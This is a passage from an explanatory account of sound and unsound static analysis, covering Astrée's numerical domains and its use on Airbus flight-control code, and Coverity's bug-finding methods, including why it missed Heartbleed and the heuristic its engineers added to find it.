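If a² < 4b, the points where Q is at most some number k fill an ellipse. Here a² is 2.25 and 4b is 2.8, so this holds. Now suppose for a moment that t is 0, so that X' = aX − bY. Putting the new pair of values, X' and X, into the formula gives

X'² − aX'X + bX² = X'(X' − aX) + bX² = (aX − bY)(−bY) + bX² = b(X² − aXY + bY²).

The result is exactly b times the old Q, so a round without input multiplies Q by 0.7. The square root of Q, which we call r, measures how far the pair (X, Y) is from zero. A round without input multiplies r by √0.7, or about 0.837. An input t adds at most |t|, and so at most 1, to r. In any round, then, the new r is at most 0.837 times the old r, plus 1.

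This has the same form as x := 0.5x + 3, so the same reasoning applies. Any bound on r of at least 1/(1 − 0.837) ≈ 6.12 holds. Squaring this gives k ≈ 37.5, and any ellipse with k at least this large passes the check. Blanchet and colleagues prove more generally that if 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, the ellipse passes when k ≥ (T/(1 − √b))², where T is the largest size of t.

The analyzer still needs a range for X to check for overflow. Within the ellipse, |X| is at most 2√(bk/(4b − a²)), which is about 13.8 with these numbers, so X stays in [−13.8, 13.8].

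That is about 50% above the true limit of 9.3. The ellipse bound is computed as if the input pushed in the worst direction for the current state in every round, which no single stream of inputs can do. In *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, Feret built a more precise domain that writes the output as an exact weighted sum of the most recent inputs and uses an ellipse only for the remaining effect of older inputs and for rounding errors. He reports bounds very close to the values he observed when running filters.

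### Rounding

The algebra above holds for exact numbers. Flight-control code mostly uses floating-point numbers, which in the 32-bit format have about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds almost every result. Rounding breaks ordinary laws of arithmetic that octagons and ellipses both depend on. For example, (x + y) + z may differ from x + (y + z). In the report on their first prototype, Blanchet and colleagues listed relations between floating-point variables as a failed approach, because rounding changed the descriptions slightly in every iteration, so the descriptions never settled.

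Miné gets round this by treating each floating-point operation as an exact operation followed by an unknown error of limited size. The expression (x + y) + z becomes x + y + z + e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is at most a tiny constant plus a tiny fraction of x + y, and e₂ has a similar limit. The analyzer allows for every error within these limits, so the values it considers always include the one the computer produces. The domains can then work with exact arithmetic.

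For the filter, rounding makes the bound on r slightly larger. Instead of √b·r + T, it becomes

(√b + d)·r + (1 + f)·T, with d = 4f(|a|√b + b)/√(4b − a²),

where f is the largest relative rounding error. If f is 2⁻²³, or about one part in 8 million, then d is about 0.0000013, and k rises by less than 0.001. So the rounding hardly changes the answer in this example, though without the correction there would be no proof about the actual program.

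The analyzer also uses floating-point numbers, because exact fractions would be too slow. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding errors can only enlarge the set of values a description covers.

*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* points out that the whole analysis may be unsound if the analyzer's designers misunderstand how the language or the processor treats floating-point numbers. For example, Miné mentions Intel processors that calculate with 80 bits and round to 32 only when they store a result in memory. On some machines, a compiler can also merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that gives a slightly different result. Blanchet and colleagues assume that the compiler does not do this.

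Rounding errors can add up over hours in some loops. Cousot and colleagues describe a program that starts with x = 1, then divides x by 3 and multiplies it by 3 forever. With exact numbers x is always 1, but with rounding it could drift, and no fixed bound passes the check. Feret designed a domain for quantities that grow by at most a constant factor plus a constant amount in each iteration. In another of Cousot and colleagues' examples, the exact value would stay within 20, but rounding could multiply the bound by 1.00000011921 in each iteration, giving a bound of about 30.7 after 3.6 million iterations. The domain also handles ordinary counters, and it replaced the clock domain in later versions.

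### Studying one family of programs

The designers developed this list of domains by investigating false alarms. They started with a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, so they could presume every alarm to be false. They ran the analyzer, picked some alarms and worked backwards through the code to find where the analysis had first lost the information it needed. Sometimes a rule was cruder than necessary or a widening had jumped too far, and they corrected it. In other cases no existing domain could express the necessary invariant, and they had to invent a new domain. A single repair usually removed dozens of alarms or more, because generated code repeats the same patterns and one loss of precision affects everything computed from it.

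The filter shows how the designers divided the work between themselves and the tool. Feret writes that finding the general shape of the property takes a person. The designers studied typical filters by hand, recognised the common form aX − bY + t, and proved that an ellipse works for all suitable values of a and b. The analyzer could then detect the form, read off a and b, and calculate k anywhere in a program, including what Blanchet and colleagues call "parts that may not have been inspected".

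The invariant for the main loop took up 4.5 megabytes of text when printed. It contained about 1,900 ellipses, 25,400 statements about the clock and 38,300 octagon constraints, and more than 16,000 numerical constants, of which at most 550 appeared in the program. No engineer could have written this by hand or replaced it with a few hints. Cousot and colleagues observe that even if the analyzer were given the correct range of every filter's output, interval analysis couldn't use it, because it couldn't show that the output stays in that range after one more round.

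They also doubt that a tool could have found the ellipse from its own failures, the way SLAM adds a missing fact after each false path. Nothing in a list of failed intervals and octagons suggests an ellipse, let alone the algorithms for computing with one. This seems right for filters, but it isn't an objection to using SLAM's method on driver rules, where the missing fact is usually something like "x > 0" and already appears in the code.

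Experts in program analysis had to build Astrée's specialized domains, which fit only one style of program. Blanchet and colleagues defend this specialization in the slides for their 2003 talk, which report that a commercial analyzer based on the same theory had failed on this software because the analyzer needed too much time and memory and raised far too many false alarms. The slides don't name the product, and the designers were hardly neutral, but the result is plausible because developers of a general-purpose tool have no reason to include a domain for second-order filters.

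This trade-off is acceptable because Astrée raises alarms when a program doesn't suit its domains. If a program contains a filter with a² > 4b, the theorem doesn't apply, and Astrée reports a possible overflow unless another domain can supply a limit. The alarm makes more work for an engineer, but it doesn't lead anyone to wrongly conclude that the program is safe. Astrée likewise rejects parts of C that it doesn't support.

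Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues, in *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems*, later extended the idea behind Feret's ellipses from digital filters to a broader class of controllers. In 2005 Cousot and colleagues expected that parallel programs, whose parts run at the same time, would require a complete redesign of how the analyzer represents memory and computes invariants. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* later reported progress on parallel programs and on checking the machine code that a compiler produces.

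## Clearing the alarms on Airbus flight-control code

The analyzer that Blanchet and colleagues started with raised 1,200 false alarms on their main program, which has 132,000 lines of C. By the time they published in 2003, the new domains and other refinements had cut the number to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. An analysis took an hour and 40 minutes and used 550 megabytes of memory.

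The team could reduce this to 40 minutes and 150 megabytes. Astrée records which octagons made its results more precise, and only 400 of the 2,600 had. They therefore ran a full analysis at night and used only the helpful octagons the next day. This is safe even after the program changes, since leaving out an octagon never causes a missed bug.

Airbus did not let the researchers change how it produced the code, even to make a library procedure easier to analyse. They also couldn't see the block diagrams behind the code, because Airbus separates design from verification so that designers' unproved assumptions don't affect the checks. Even so, Astrée reached zero alarms on the A340 software that November.

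The people who built the tool got these results, and it was less clear whether engineers at Airbus could repeat them on another program. Two of those engineers, Delmas and Souyris (2007), describe their attempt in *Astrée: from Research to Industry*.

### Why one alarm is too many

Delmas and Souyris point out that Airbus engineers have to investigate every alarm because they use Astrée to prove that no runtime error can occur, and a single open alarm would leave that unproven.

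An open alarm can also hide other errors. Suppose an array t has four items, numbered 0 to 3, the variable x is 1, and i is somewhere between 0 and 10. The program writes 0 into item i of t and then computes 1/x. If i is greater than 3, the program writes outside the array and may overwrite x with 0, which would make the division fail too. Astrée raises an alarm at the write but none at the division, because after the write it considers only values of i from 0 to 3. It can hardly account for the other values, since a write outside the array could change any variable or even the program's own instructions. The missing alarm therefore means only that the division is safe if the write was. An engineer who wrongly dismisses the first alarm may lose the guarantee for everything that runs afterwards.

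Astrée's developers later made an exception for integer overflow. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) says that the analyzer now reports the overflow and by default continues with the wrapped-around value. It continues because the programmer may have intended the overflow, and ignoring what happens next could hide a more serious error.

Engineers can in principle clear an alarm by proving by hand that the error cannot happen. But Blanchet and colleagues estimate that this would take several person-years if 5 per cent of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms. People also make mistakes in such proofs. Airbus therefore wanted its engineers to adjust the analysis until Astrée itself could prove the flagged operation safe.

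### From 467 alarms to 11

The program that Delmas and Souyris analysed had about 200,000 lines of C and over 10,000 global variables, and each run took about six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms.

An alarm message gives the exact place in the code, the chain of calls that leads there, and the range that Astrée computed. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, a companion paper by Souyris and Delmas about the same program, shows an alarm about converting a floating-point number to a 32-bit integer, the same kind of conversion that failed on Ariane 5. Astrée had computed a range of about −7 billion to 7 billion, but a 32-bit integer can only hold values from about −2.1 billion to 2.1 billion. The engineer then has to find out whether such large numbers can occur or whether the analysis was too imprecise.

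To find the cause of an alarm, the engineer looks up the range of each variable in the failing operation, then works backwards through the ranges of the variables they were computed from. Block diagrams make this easier because the engineer can write a range next to each arrow. The cause is usually where a range suddenly becomes much larger for no apparent reason. Delmas and Souyris recommend starting with procedures that the program uses in many places, and with alarms early in the data flow, because fixing one of these often removes many later alarms.

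The full analysis takes six hours, so the engineer next copies the suspicious code into a small program that Astrée can analyse much faster. The engineer gives the program's inputs the ranges that Astrée computed in the full analysis. Occasionally an alarm disappears in the small program without any fix. That suggests the alarm is false but doesn't prove it, so the engineer always has to run the full analysis again.

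Many of the 467 alarms came from a piece of code called SYNC. Judging by its instructions, SYNC smooths the switch from one signal to another. At the switch, it stores the gap between the new signal and its current output, then closes this gap over the next 17 rounds. At one place in the program, SYNC's input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée computed an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million, about 200 times as wide. That output fed a second SYNC. Astrée computed that the second SYNC's output could span the full range of a 32-bit floating-point number, and reported a possible overflow.

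None of Astrée's domains suited this code, and the engineers had no setting that would help. They sent a small example to the developers, who found that Astrée was widening too often. Each new gap depends on the previous output, so when widening enlarges the output's range, the gap's range grows too, which enlarges the output's range again. The developers added an option to widen intervals half as often, which gives the ranges more time to settle between widenings. This removed all the SYNC alarms, leaving 327 other alarms.

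The next group of alarms came from a procedure that interpolates, or estimates values between the points of a table. Its last step divides by the distance between two neighbouring points. If the points are 0, 10 and 30, that distance is either 10 or 20. But if Astrée analyses both pairs of neighbouring points together, it records that the lower point is in [0, 10] and the upper one in [10, 30]. It then computes a distance in [0, 30], which includes zero. On the real program, one of the ranges Astrée reported was [0, 45].

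The engineers added two instructions in the procedure, telling Astrée to analyse each position separately and combine the results only after the division. This removed the alarms in the procedure and many others that depended on its results, leaving 11.

### Alarms that were not false

For one of the last 11 alarms, Astrée reported a possible division by zero where the code divides 460,800 by the sum of two hardware registers, which are storage locations that a device outside the program can change. The code first checks whether either register is below 25 and, if so, uses a fixed value of 9,216 instead of dividing. This check guarantees a sum of at least 50 only if the registers do not change before the division. Delmas and Souyris write that this is "obviously not a false alarm".

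They don't explain why, but they mention that the engineers had declared both registers "volatile", meaning that their values can change at any time. The likely explanation is that the program reads each register once for the check and again for the division, and the hardware could set both to zero in between. Astrée's message fits this explanation. It gives the sum a range of 0 to 131,070 (twice the largest 16-bit number), so Astrée evidently didn't assume that the registers still held the values that had passed the check. The usual remedy is to copy each register into an ordinary variable and use the copy for both the check and the division. Testing would be very unlikely to find this error, because the registers would have to change between the two reads.

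Souyris and Delmas describe another, much less dangerous true alarm. The program added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a signed 32-bit integer, which is too small to hold it. Most compilers do what the programmer intended, but the C standard leaves the result up to each compiler. Rewriting one of the constants fixes the problem.

Delmas and Souyris report that the number of alarms eventually fell to zero. The companion paper reports this only for false alarms. Neither paper explains what Airbus did about the registers.

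### How much help the engineers needed

Both papers conclude that a "non-expert user from industry" can clear the alarms on a real program. This is fair if "non-expert" means somebody who doesn't design analyzers. But Souyris and Delmas also write that users must know enough about the principles of abstract interpretation, and the engineers could not have removed the SYNC alarms without the developers' new option.

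The engineers needed help from Astrée's developers again with a program that reformats data, which is at the edge of the family of programs Astrée was designed for. The program uses a table of 52 entries, each giving a starting position in a second table and the number of items to read from there. No entry leads past position 1118, where the useful data end. But Astrée combined the highest starting position, 1117, with the largest number of items, 342, and raised an alarm because it calculated that the program might read position 1458. The engineers set Astrée to analyse each entry separately, which gave a precise limit, but the alarm disappeared only after the developers had improved how intervals and octagons exchange results.

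Delmas and Souyris therefore expect customers and suppliers of such tools to work closely together. The customer has to reveal a lot about its programs, and the supplier must be ready to add domains whenever a change in a program makes the analysis too imprecise.

### What the proof assumes

Even when Astrée raises no alarms, its result depends on the accuracy of the information people give it. For this program, the engineers specified the range of every input. If a sensor produces a value outside its range, the proof doesn't cover what happens next. An analyzer given Ariane 4's velocities would have found no error in the conversion that led to the loss of Ariane 5.

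The proof also assumes that the main loop runs for at most 3.6 million rounds, a limit meant to cover the longest flight. At one round every 10 milliseconds, a rate Souyris and Delmas mention as an example, this is ten hours. Blanchet and colleagues leave it to a separate analysis to show that each round finishes before the next clock tick.

Astrée analyses only C, so the engineers rewrote some assembly procedures (written directly in the processor's instructions) in C and removed others. They also replaced some library procedures with simple models. The model of the sine procedure, for example, returns an arbitrary number between −1 and 1. This range includes every result a correct sine procedure can return, but the proof does not cover a faulty procedure that returns 1.5.

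Astrée relies on such models and ranges without checking them. By contrast, instructions such as "analyse each table position separately" are only suggestions for finding a proof, and Astrée still checks every step. A bad suggestion can waste time or leave a false alarm, but it can't make the proof wrong. Airbus engineers can therefore try dozens of suggestions and need to review only the statements about the outside world.

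The proof also depends on the compiler, since an aircraft runs machine code and a faulty compiler could introduce an error that isn't in the C code. And it depends on Astrée, which is a large program and may have bugs.

### From the A380 to concurrent software

In January 2004 the developers began extending Astrée for the flight-control software of the A380. According to École Normale Supérieure, Airbus was using it on that software by the end of the year, before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. Miné and Delmas report that by 2015 Airbus was using it on control programs of up to 650,000 lines at the highest level of criticality.

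All these programs execute their steps in a fixed order. Much other aircraft software is concurrent, meaning that several threads take turns on the processor and share variables. One thread can interrupt another at almost any point, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Astrée's original method is unsound for such programs, so researchers built an extension for them called AstréeA.

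AstréeA first analyses each thread on its own and records which values the thread may write to shared variables. It then analyses every thread again, allowing for the values the others may write, and repeats this until no new values appear. Suppose one thread sets x to 1 and then divides by x, while another sometimes sets x to 0. The division looks safe in the first pass, but in the second AstréeA allows for x becoming 0 just before the division and raises an alarm. If both threads use a lock to protect x, AstréeA can take that into account and avoid the alarm.

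Miné and Delmas tried it on cockpit software with 15 threads and 2.1 million lines of C, most of it generated automatically. The analysis took 24 hours. Early experiments produced more than 12,000 alarms, and new domains and over 2,000 hand-written instructions for the analyzer reduced the count to 1,095. Airbus engineers still had 8,573 and 10,735 alarms on two versions of a similar program for another aircraft, and each run took more than six days.

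With so many open alarms, these results are not a proof. Miné and Delmas don't demand zero alarms for such software, which is less critical than flight controls. They aim for one alarm per 500 lines of hand-written code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code, and say they have almost reached this. But their own percentages work out to about one alarm per 125 hand-written lines in the first program and one per 25 in the newer version of the second. The first program had fewer alarms per line because researchers had spent more time adapting the analyzer to it, much as they had for the A340.

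Analyzing concurrent programs also requires more assumptions. These programs constantly call the operating system, so the researchers wrote a 3,900-line model of 66 of its procedures. The analysis is sound only if this model includes everything the real system can do. AstréeA also assumes that all threads share one processor core. This matched aircraft practice at the time, but threads on different cores can run simultaneously.

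*Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level* describes Astrée's support for additional operating systems, including those that follow the OSEK and AUTOSAR standards used in cars. Astrée also reports all data races, which occur when threads access the same variable without proper protection and at least one of them changes it.

### What the proof can replace

Aviation authorities require aircraft software to comply with DO-178, an international standard for developing and checking it. Complying is expensive. *Formalise to automate*, a 2018 description of Airbus's new development process, reports that verification accounted for about 70 per cent of the company's development costs. A proof saves much of this money only if the authorities accept it in place of another form of verification. Engineers call this acceptance certification credit.

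This was difficult under DO-178B, the older version of the standard, which mentioned mathematical proof as an alternative but gave no guidance on it. DO-178C has applied to new software since 2014, and its supplement DO-333 explains how to use such methods. The main condition is soundness. A company has to justify that its method never declares a property true when it may be false. Miné and Delmas conclude that unsound bug finders can't be used for this purpose, however useful they are for debugging.

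A sound analysis can replace some source code review, such as looking for uninitialized variables and arithmetic problems. It can also replace some tests of the machine code, including tests for overflows and for access beyond the end of an array. To replace those tests, the company must also show that what it proved about the source code is still true of the machine code. A proof about runtime errors doesn't replace any of the checks that the software meets its functional requirements.

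Before a company can claim credit for a tool, the tool has to go through a process called qualification. In 2015 Airbus planned to qualify Astrée "in the near future". Three years later, Brahmi and colleagues still described Astrée as a tool that Airbus used "prior to certification". By then the company was claiming credit for other static analyzers, which compute a program's maximum running time and memory use or check its flow of data. So for more than a decade after the A340 proof, Astrée seems to have given Airbus extra assurance without officially replacing any required check.

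Meanwhile, Airbus had also begun using Astrée to support its work with Frama-C, which it used to prove that individual procedures do what their specifications require. To keep them simpler, these proofs assumed that pointers were valid and that no arithmetic overflowed, and Astrée checked both assumptions. Airbus's design tools generated the input ranges for Astrée, which reduced the risk of someone copying a range incorrectly.

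To use Astrée in place of tests on machine code, Airbus needed a compiler it could trust. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved mathematically that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announces CompCert's qualification in early 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional aircraft. According to AbsInt, this is the first time anyone can claim certification credit for using a compiler on critical aircraft software. The credit is for CompCert, not Astrée, but it supplies the link between source code and machine code that DO-333 requires. Brahmi and colleagues had named an ATR Multi-Function Computer as one of the next projects for their process, which includes Astrée, so Airbus's engineers may well have used both tools on it.

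Miné and Delmas expected a further benefit from combining the two tools. Programmers often add run-time checks against bad values, and if Astrée proves that a check is never needed, Airbus could remove it. This would make programs faster and easier to test. It would also make them depend more on the assumptions behind the proof, because a removed check might have caught an input outside its assumed range.

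## How Coverity finds bugs without proving their absence

Bessey and colleagues describe how Coverity, in its early years, sold its analyzer through trials that usually lasted one day. An engineer ran the tool in the morning on a customer's code, often millions of lines that nobody at Coverity had seen before, and presented the results that afternoon. Airbus engineers had cleared their alarms over repeated six-hour runs on a program they knew well, but Coverity's staff had no time to adapt the analysis to the program or remove bad reports. The tool had to find serious bugs with few false alarms on its first run, and its designers gave up any promise to find them all.

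### Following a lock along program paths

Coverity grew out of research at Stanford University. *Checking System Rules Using System-Specific, Programmer-Written Compiler Extensions*, by Engler, Chelf and colleagues, showed how a system's developers can write small programs, called checkers, that look for violations of its rules. A typical checker is a state machine, much like SDV's lock rule, that runs along the paths through the code.

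One checker looks for violations of the rule that code must release any lock it acquires. A procedure in Linux acquired the kernel's main lock and then tested whether a certain count was zero. If it was, the procedure printed a message and returned without releasing the lock. Otherwise it released the lock. The checker is in the state "locked" when it reaches the test, and it follows both branches. It goes back to "unlocked" on the branch that releases the lock. The other branch ends while the state is still "locked", so the checker reports a missing release.

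SLAM would build a simplified program that allows everything the driver can do, and then search all of it. Coverity does neither and reports violations only on the paths it follows, so an empty report doesn't prove that the other paths are free of them.

Following every path is impractical because a procedure with 20 tests in a row can have about a million paths. The checker records the states in which it has reached each point. If it reaches a point again in the same state, it stops following that path, because continuing would repeat earlier work. A single lock has two states, so the checker needs to continue from each point at most twice.

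This works less well when the analyzer tracks many facts at once, because it rarely encounters exactly the same combination again. *A couple billion lines of code later*, by Chou, Chelf and colleagues, describes a shortcut in which the analyzer stops if it has encountered each fact at that point before, even on different paths. Suppose it first arrives with x equal to 0 and a flag off, and then with x equal to 5 and the flag on. If it arrives a third time with x equal to 0 and the flag on, it stops because neither fact is new. But if the program goes on to divide by x only when the flag is on, the analyzer misses a division by zero that occurs only on the third path. The slides call the shortcut a "deal with the devil" that the designers would make again. They also report that Coverity once lost a huge sale because the tool found lots of bugs but missed a particular division by zero.

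Some of the paths that a checker follows can't occur in any real run, for example because they require x to be 0 at one test and not 0 at the next. In *Static Analysis Tools in Industry* (2011), Coverity co-founder Andy Chou lists several solvers that Coverity used to detect such contradictions. To save time, Coverity ran them only after a checker had found a possible bug. Coverity drops the report if a solver finds a contradiction, whereas SLAM uses the contradiction to improve its proof.

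To follow behaviour across calls, Coverity analyses each procedure once, starting with those that call no others. It keeps a procedure summary, a short description of what the procedure does, and uses it wherever other code calls that procedure. It therefore needs to hold only one procedure and a set of summaries in memory at a time. Chou reports that analysing 700,000 lines of Android's kernel took ten minutes, with eight analyses running in parallel.

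### The case for leaving things out

Coverity skips troublesome code such as assembly and does little to work out which pointers may refer to the same memory. According to Chou, the usual ways of doing this for a large program lump many pointers together, which causes a huge number of false alarms and adds steps to the tool's reasoning that make no sense to programmers. He also says Coverity hardly used abstract interpretation, the basis of Astrée.

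Bessey and colleagues defend unsoundness as a practical way to start with the easiest cases, but Chou and colleagues go further and call soundness "often a distraction". They argue that a tool can be sound only for weak properties, while users want a program with no bugs of any kind. A simple first analysis finds most bugs of one kind, so the next month of work is more useful on another kind. They also cite the engineering principle that it makes little sense to push the error rate of one part of a system far below that of the others.

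If a program crashes for ten reasons, eliminating one may help less than making all ten half as common. But the same principle favours soundness for flight controls, where engineers have already made the other causes of failure very rare. The argument also depends on counting bugs, and by the slides' own account, nobody has a good way to find the few that matter most. The slides propose an experiment, described as easy, to compare how many bugs sound and unsound tools find, but give no results.

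### Inferring rules from the code

Someone still has to supply the rules for a checker to enforce. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, a 2001 paper by Engler, Chen and colleagues, described knowing what to check as the biggest obstacle to finding many bugs. Hundreds or thousands of people had written Linux and documented almost none of its rules, so the researchers looked for the rules in the code.

The researchers behind Coverity started by looking for contradictions in code. A pointer that points to nothing holds the special value null, and reading through it normally crashes the program. A programmer who reads through a pointer must believe that it isn't null, and one who tests whether it is null must believe that it could be. In one Linux driver, a procedure read data through a pointer called tty and tested three lines later whether tty was null. Either the test was pointless or the earlier read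 could crash the kernel, and an analyzer can report the contradiction without working out which. Programmers had copied this code into twenty places.

Another driver checked whether a pointer called card was null and, if so, printed an error message that included a number read through card. Reading through the null pointer would have caused a crash.

In Linux 2.4.7, the researchers found 102 bugs in which code used a pointer before testing whether it was null, with 4 false alarms. They found another 79 in which code used a pointer after a test had shown it was null, with 26 false alarms. The checker for this second kind of bug was fewer than 50 lines of code.

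Contradictions can also reveal security holes. A kernel must not read directly through an address that an ordinary program supplies, because a hostile program could supply any address. Special copying procedures handle such addresses safely. If kernel code passes a pointer to one of these procedures and also reads through it directly, one of the two must be a mistake. This check found 35 security holes in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, all of which led to patches, and raised 19 false alarms.

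Other rules show up only as habits. If code nearly always calls procedure B after procedure A, there may be a rule that B must follow A, or it may be a coincidence. The researchers treated every such pattern as a rule, looked for violations, and ranked the resulting reports by

z = (e/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number where the code follows it, and p is the expected share, usually assumed to be 0.9. The score z measures how far e/n lies above p, in units of the variation expected by chance. If the code follows a pattern in 9 of 10 places, z is 0. For 99 of 100 it is 0.09/0.03 = 3, and for 999 of 1,000 it is about 10.4. Each of these patterns has exactly one exception, but an exception to something programmers did 999 times is much more likely to be a mistake, so it goes to the top of the list.

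At first the researchers used z to decide which rules to accept. They got too many false alarms when they set the threshold too low and found nothing interesting when they set it too high. Ranking the individual reports worked better, because a person could read from the top and stop when too many were false.

A search for pairs of calls such as "lock" and "unlock" extracted about 130,000 different sequences of calls from Linux 2.4.1 and gave extra weight to procedures whose names contained words like "acquire" or "release". It found 23 bugs and raised 11 false alarms. One bug was in a sound driver, which acquired the kernel's main lock and failed to release it after an error. Programmers had copied that code into four other drivers.

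The same method can identify procedures that may fail, such as those that request memory. If nearly every caller checks the result, a caller that doesn't is suspicious. The method found 195 missing checks in the two systems, with 37 false alarms. Of the missing checks, 116 involved procedures that the researchers hadn't known could fail.

One false alarm from this checker led the researchers to an error of a kind they had never thought to look for, which they considered among the worst of the more than a thousand they had examined. A Linux procedure returned a pointer when it succeeded and an error number encoded as a pointer when it failed. The checker flagged one caller for not testing for null, though that caller handled failures correctly. When the researchers looked into why it had been flagged, they found another caller that did test for null. Since the encoded number wasn't null, this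 second caller would have treated a failure as a success and written to an arbitrary place in memory.

These counts show that the method finds real bugs, but not how many it missed. Engler and colleagues read only the top of each ranked list, where they expected the fewest false alarms. They were not kernel developers and may have misjudged some reports, but they sent almost all the bugs to kernel developers, and many led to immediate patches. The method also assumes that programmers are usually right. If most of them break a rule, the analyzer will infer the wrong rule or none at all.

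According to Chou and colleagues, Coverity's product left out statistical inference and ranking because customers wanted stable results they could understand. An estimated factor of ten was lost as a result, according to the slides. Contradictions remained central, and the slides call the null-pointer check trivial but "probably [the] best checker".

### Getting hold of the code and reading it

When Bessey and colleagues began selling the tool, they thought it needed little more than "a pretty box". They soon learned that the number of bugs it found depended first on how much of a customer's code it could read.

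A large program has thousands of files, and a build system selects the right ones and runs the compiler on each with particular settings. Coverity needed the same files and settings, but customers almost never let it change their build systems. In 2002 its engineers recorded the commands that the build printed, replaced the compiler's name with their tool's, and ran the commands again. This failed at companies that used an unfamiliar build system. At one large customer, their script misread a directory name and moved to the top level of the disk, where the build's normal clean-up command deleted every file on the machine.

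Coverity then wrote a program that starts the customer's build and intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system. These requests show exactly which compiler runs, in which directory and with which options. The customer only has to type one extra word before the usual command. Chou and colleagues say this program was probably the crucial technical feature in the company's early success, and wonder whether it mattered more than the quality of the analysis.

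The tool also had to read the source code. Bessey and colleagues claim that "the C language does not exist", meaning that programmers write whatever their compiler accepts, and most compilers depart from the standard. One networking company had declared a procedure with two inputs of the same name, which the standard forbids but the company's compiler allowed. The declaration was in a header, a file whose text is included in other files, and every file in the system included it, so Coverity rejected the entire program. The customer concluded that the tool couldn't read C.

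Coverity licensed a commercial component for reading C and C++ whose developers had worked on this problem since 1989, but it was not enough. By early 2009 Coverity's engineers had modified the component in more than 406 places and written about 13,300 lines of translation code for 18 common compilers, with 160 to 1,848 lines for each. Most often this code deleted whatever the tool couldn't read. A full-time team worked only on this. Some customers used compilers so old that Coverity had to buy copies on eBay. Hardly any customers would show their code, so sales engineers typed out from memory the lines the tool couldn't read.

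Because Coverity was unsound, it could delete assembly code and check everything else, whereas Airbus engineers had to rewrite assembly procedures in C so that Astrée's proof would cover them. As a result, Coverity may miss bugs in the deleted code or in how other code depends on it.

### Very simple checks

Bessey and colleagues found that errors needing little analysis were often the best ones to report, since each extra step of analysis can go wrong and makes the error harder to explain. Their favourite example comes from the X Window System, which draws windows on many Unix computers. One of its tests was meant to stop ordinary users from choosing certain risky options when the program was running with an administrator's rights. The code should have called the procedure geteuid to find out whose rights the program had, then compared the result with 0. But the programmer left out the parentheses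 that make it a call, so the code compared the procedure's memory address with 0. That address is never 0, so the test never stopped anyone, and any local user could take full control of the machine.

A Coverity engineer wrote the checker that found this security hole as a quick exercise to learn the system. The company kept the checker in the product only because there was no reason to leave it out. Someone published an exploit five hours after the hole was publicly announced.

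Chou and colleagues describe another case from a trial at a company that made chemotherapy machines. In a simplified version of the code, a procedure first tests whether the selected tube is tube 0. If not, it tests for tube 0 again, where the programmer clearly meant tube 1. The second branch can never run, so when somebody selects tube 1, the procedure mixes drugs using settings that nobody has filled in. Coverity has a check for code that can never run. The customer's engineers left the meeting to fix the bug.

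### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the public learned about Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. *The Role of Static Analysis in Heartbleed* (Sass, 2015) reports that it affected more than half a million websites. OpenSSL lets a computer send a short message and ask for the same message back, to confirm that the connection still works. The sender also states the message's length, and OpenSSL copied that many bytes into its reply without checking that the message was that long. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 65,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords.

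An analyzer needs no knowledge of encryption to look for reads beyond the end of a message. Coverity was already scanning OpenSSL through a free service for open-source projects. John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, went through some of the 151 defects the service reported and found that Heartbleed was not among them. He then switched off OpenSSL's own memory management, which can confuse an analyzer. Coverity reported 173 new defects but still missed Heartbleed.

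The natural way to find Heartbleed is taint analysis, which tracks whether data from an untrusted source can reach a sensitive operation. Lippert, who worked at Coverity at the time, explains in *Heartbleed and static analysis* (2014) that any call to memcpy, the standard C function for copying memory, could be such an operation. These calls were easy to identify, but it was much harder for the tool to establish that the length passed to memcpy came from an untrusted source.

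*Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, Chou's account for Black Duck, explains why Coverity missed the bug. Coverity tried to follow untrusted data from the library call that reads it into the program's own data structures. In OpenSSL, Chou and a colleague struggled to follow this convoluted route even by hand. An analysis that pursued all such routes could raise huge numbers of false alarms or take far too long. Coverity's compromise between these problems left Heartbleed undetected, and no change of settings helped.

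Chou and his colleague then noticed that OpenSSL rearranges the bytes of the length. The length arrives as two bytes with the more significant one first, as is normal on networks. Most PCs store numbers the other way round, so programs have to reorder the bytes. For example, the bytes 1 and 2 become 1 × 256 + 2 = 258. Few programs do this for any other reason, so Coverity's engineers made the analyzer treat any number assembled this way as untrusted. The analyzer raises an alarm only if the number then reaches a sensitive operation, for instance as the length of a copy. The analyzer found Heartbleed with this heuristic, and the company soon shipped a version that included the heuristic, as Lippert reports. Trail of Bits' *Using Static Analysis and Clang To Find Heartbleed* (2014) describes trying the same idea with a free analyzer.

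The new check also flagged "a handful" of other places in OpenSSL. Chou wrote that his team believed, or at least hoped, that these were false alarms, and that they had not seen a flood of them. He planned to try the check on more than 60 million lines of open-source code, but the account gives no false-alarm rate. Regehr's *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed* raises a harder problem, which is that the analyzer must decide which of a program's tests make an untrusted number safe to use. It will miss bugs if it accepts any test and raise false alarms about careful code if it demands too much. Readers of his post pointed out that graphics and cryptographic code also rearranges bytes for harmless reasons. Regehr replied that this didn't seem to cause many false alarms in OpenSSL, perhaps because the resulting numbers are rarely used as lengths.

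The heuristic was a clever repair, but the engineers already knew about Heartbleed when they designed it, so finding that bug is weak evidence that it would find the next one like it. The heuristic can't recognize untrusted lengths in a program that reads them without rearranging any bytes.

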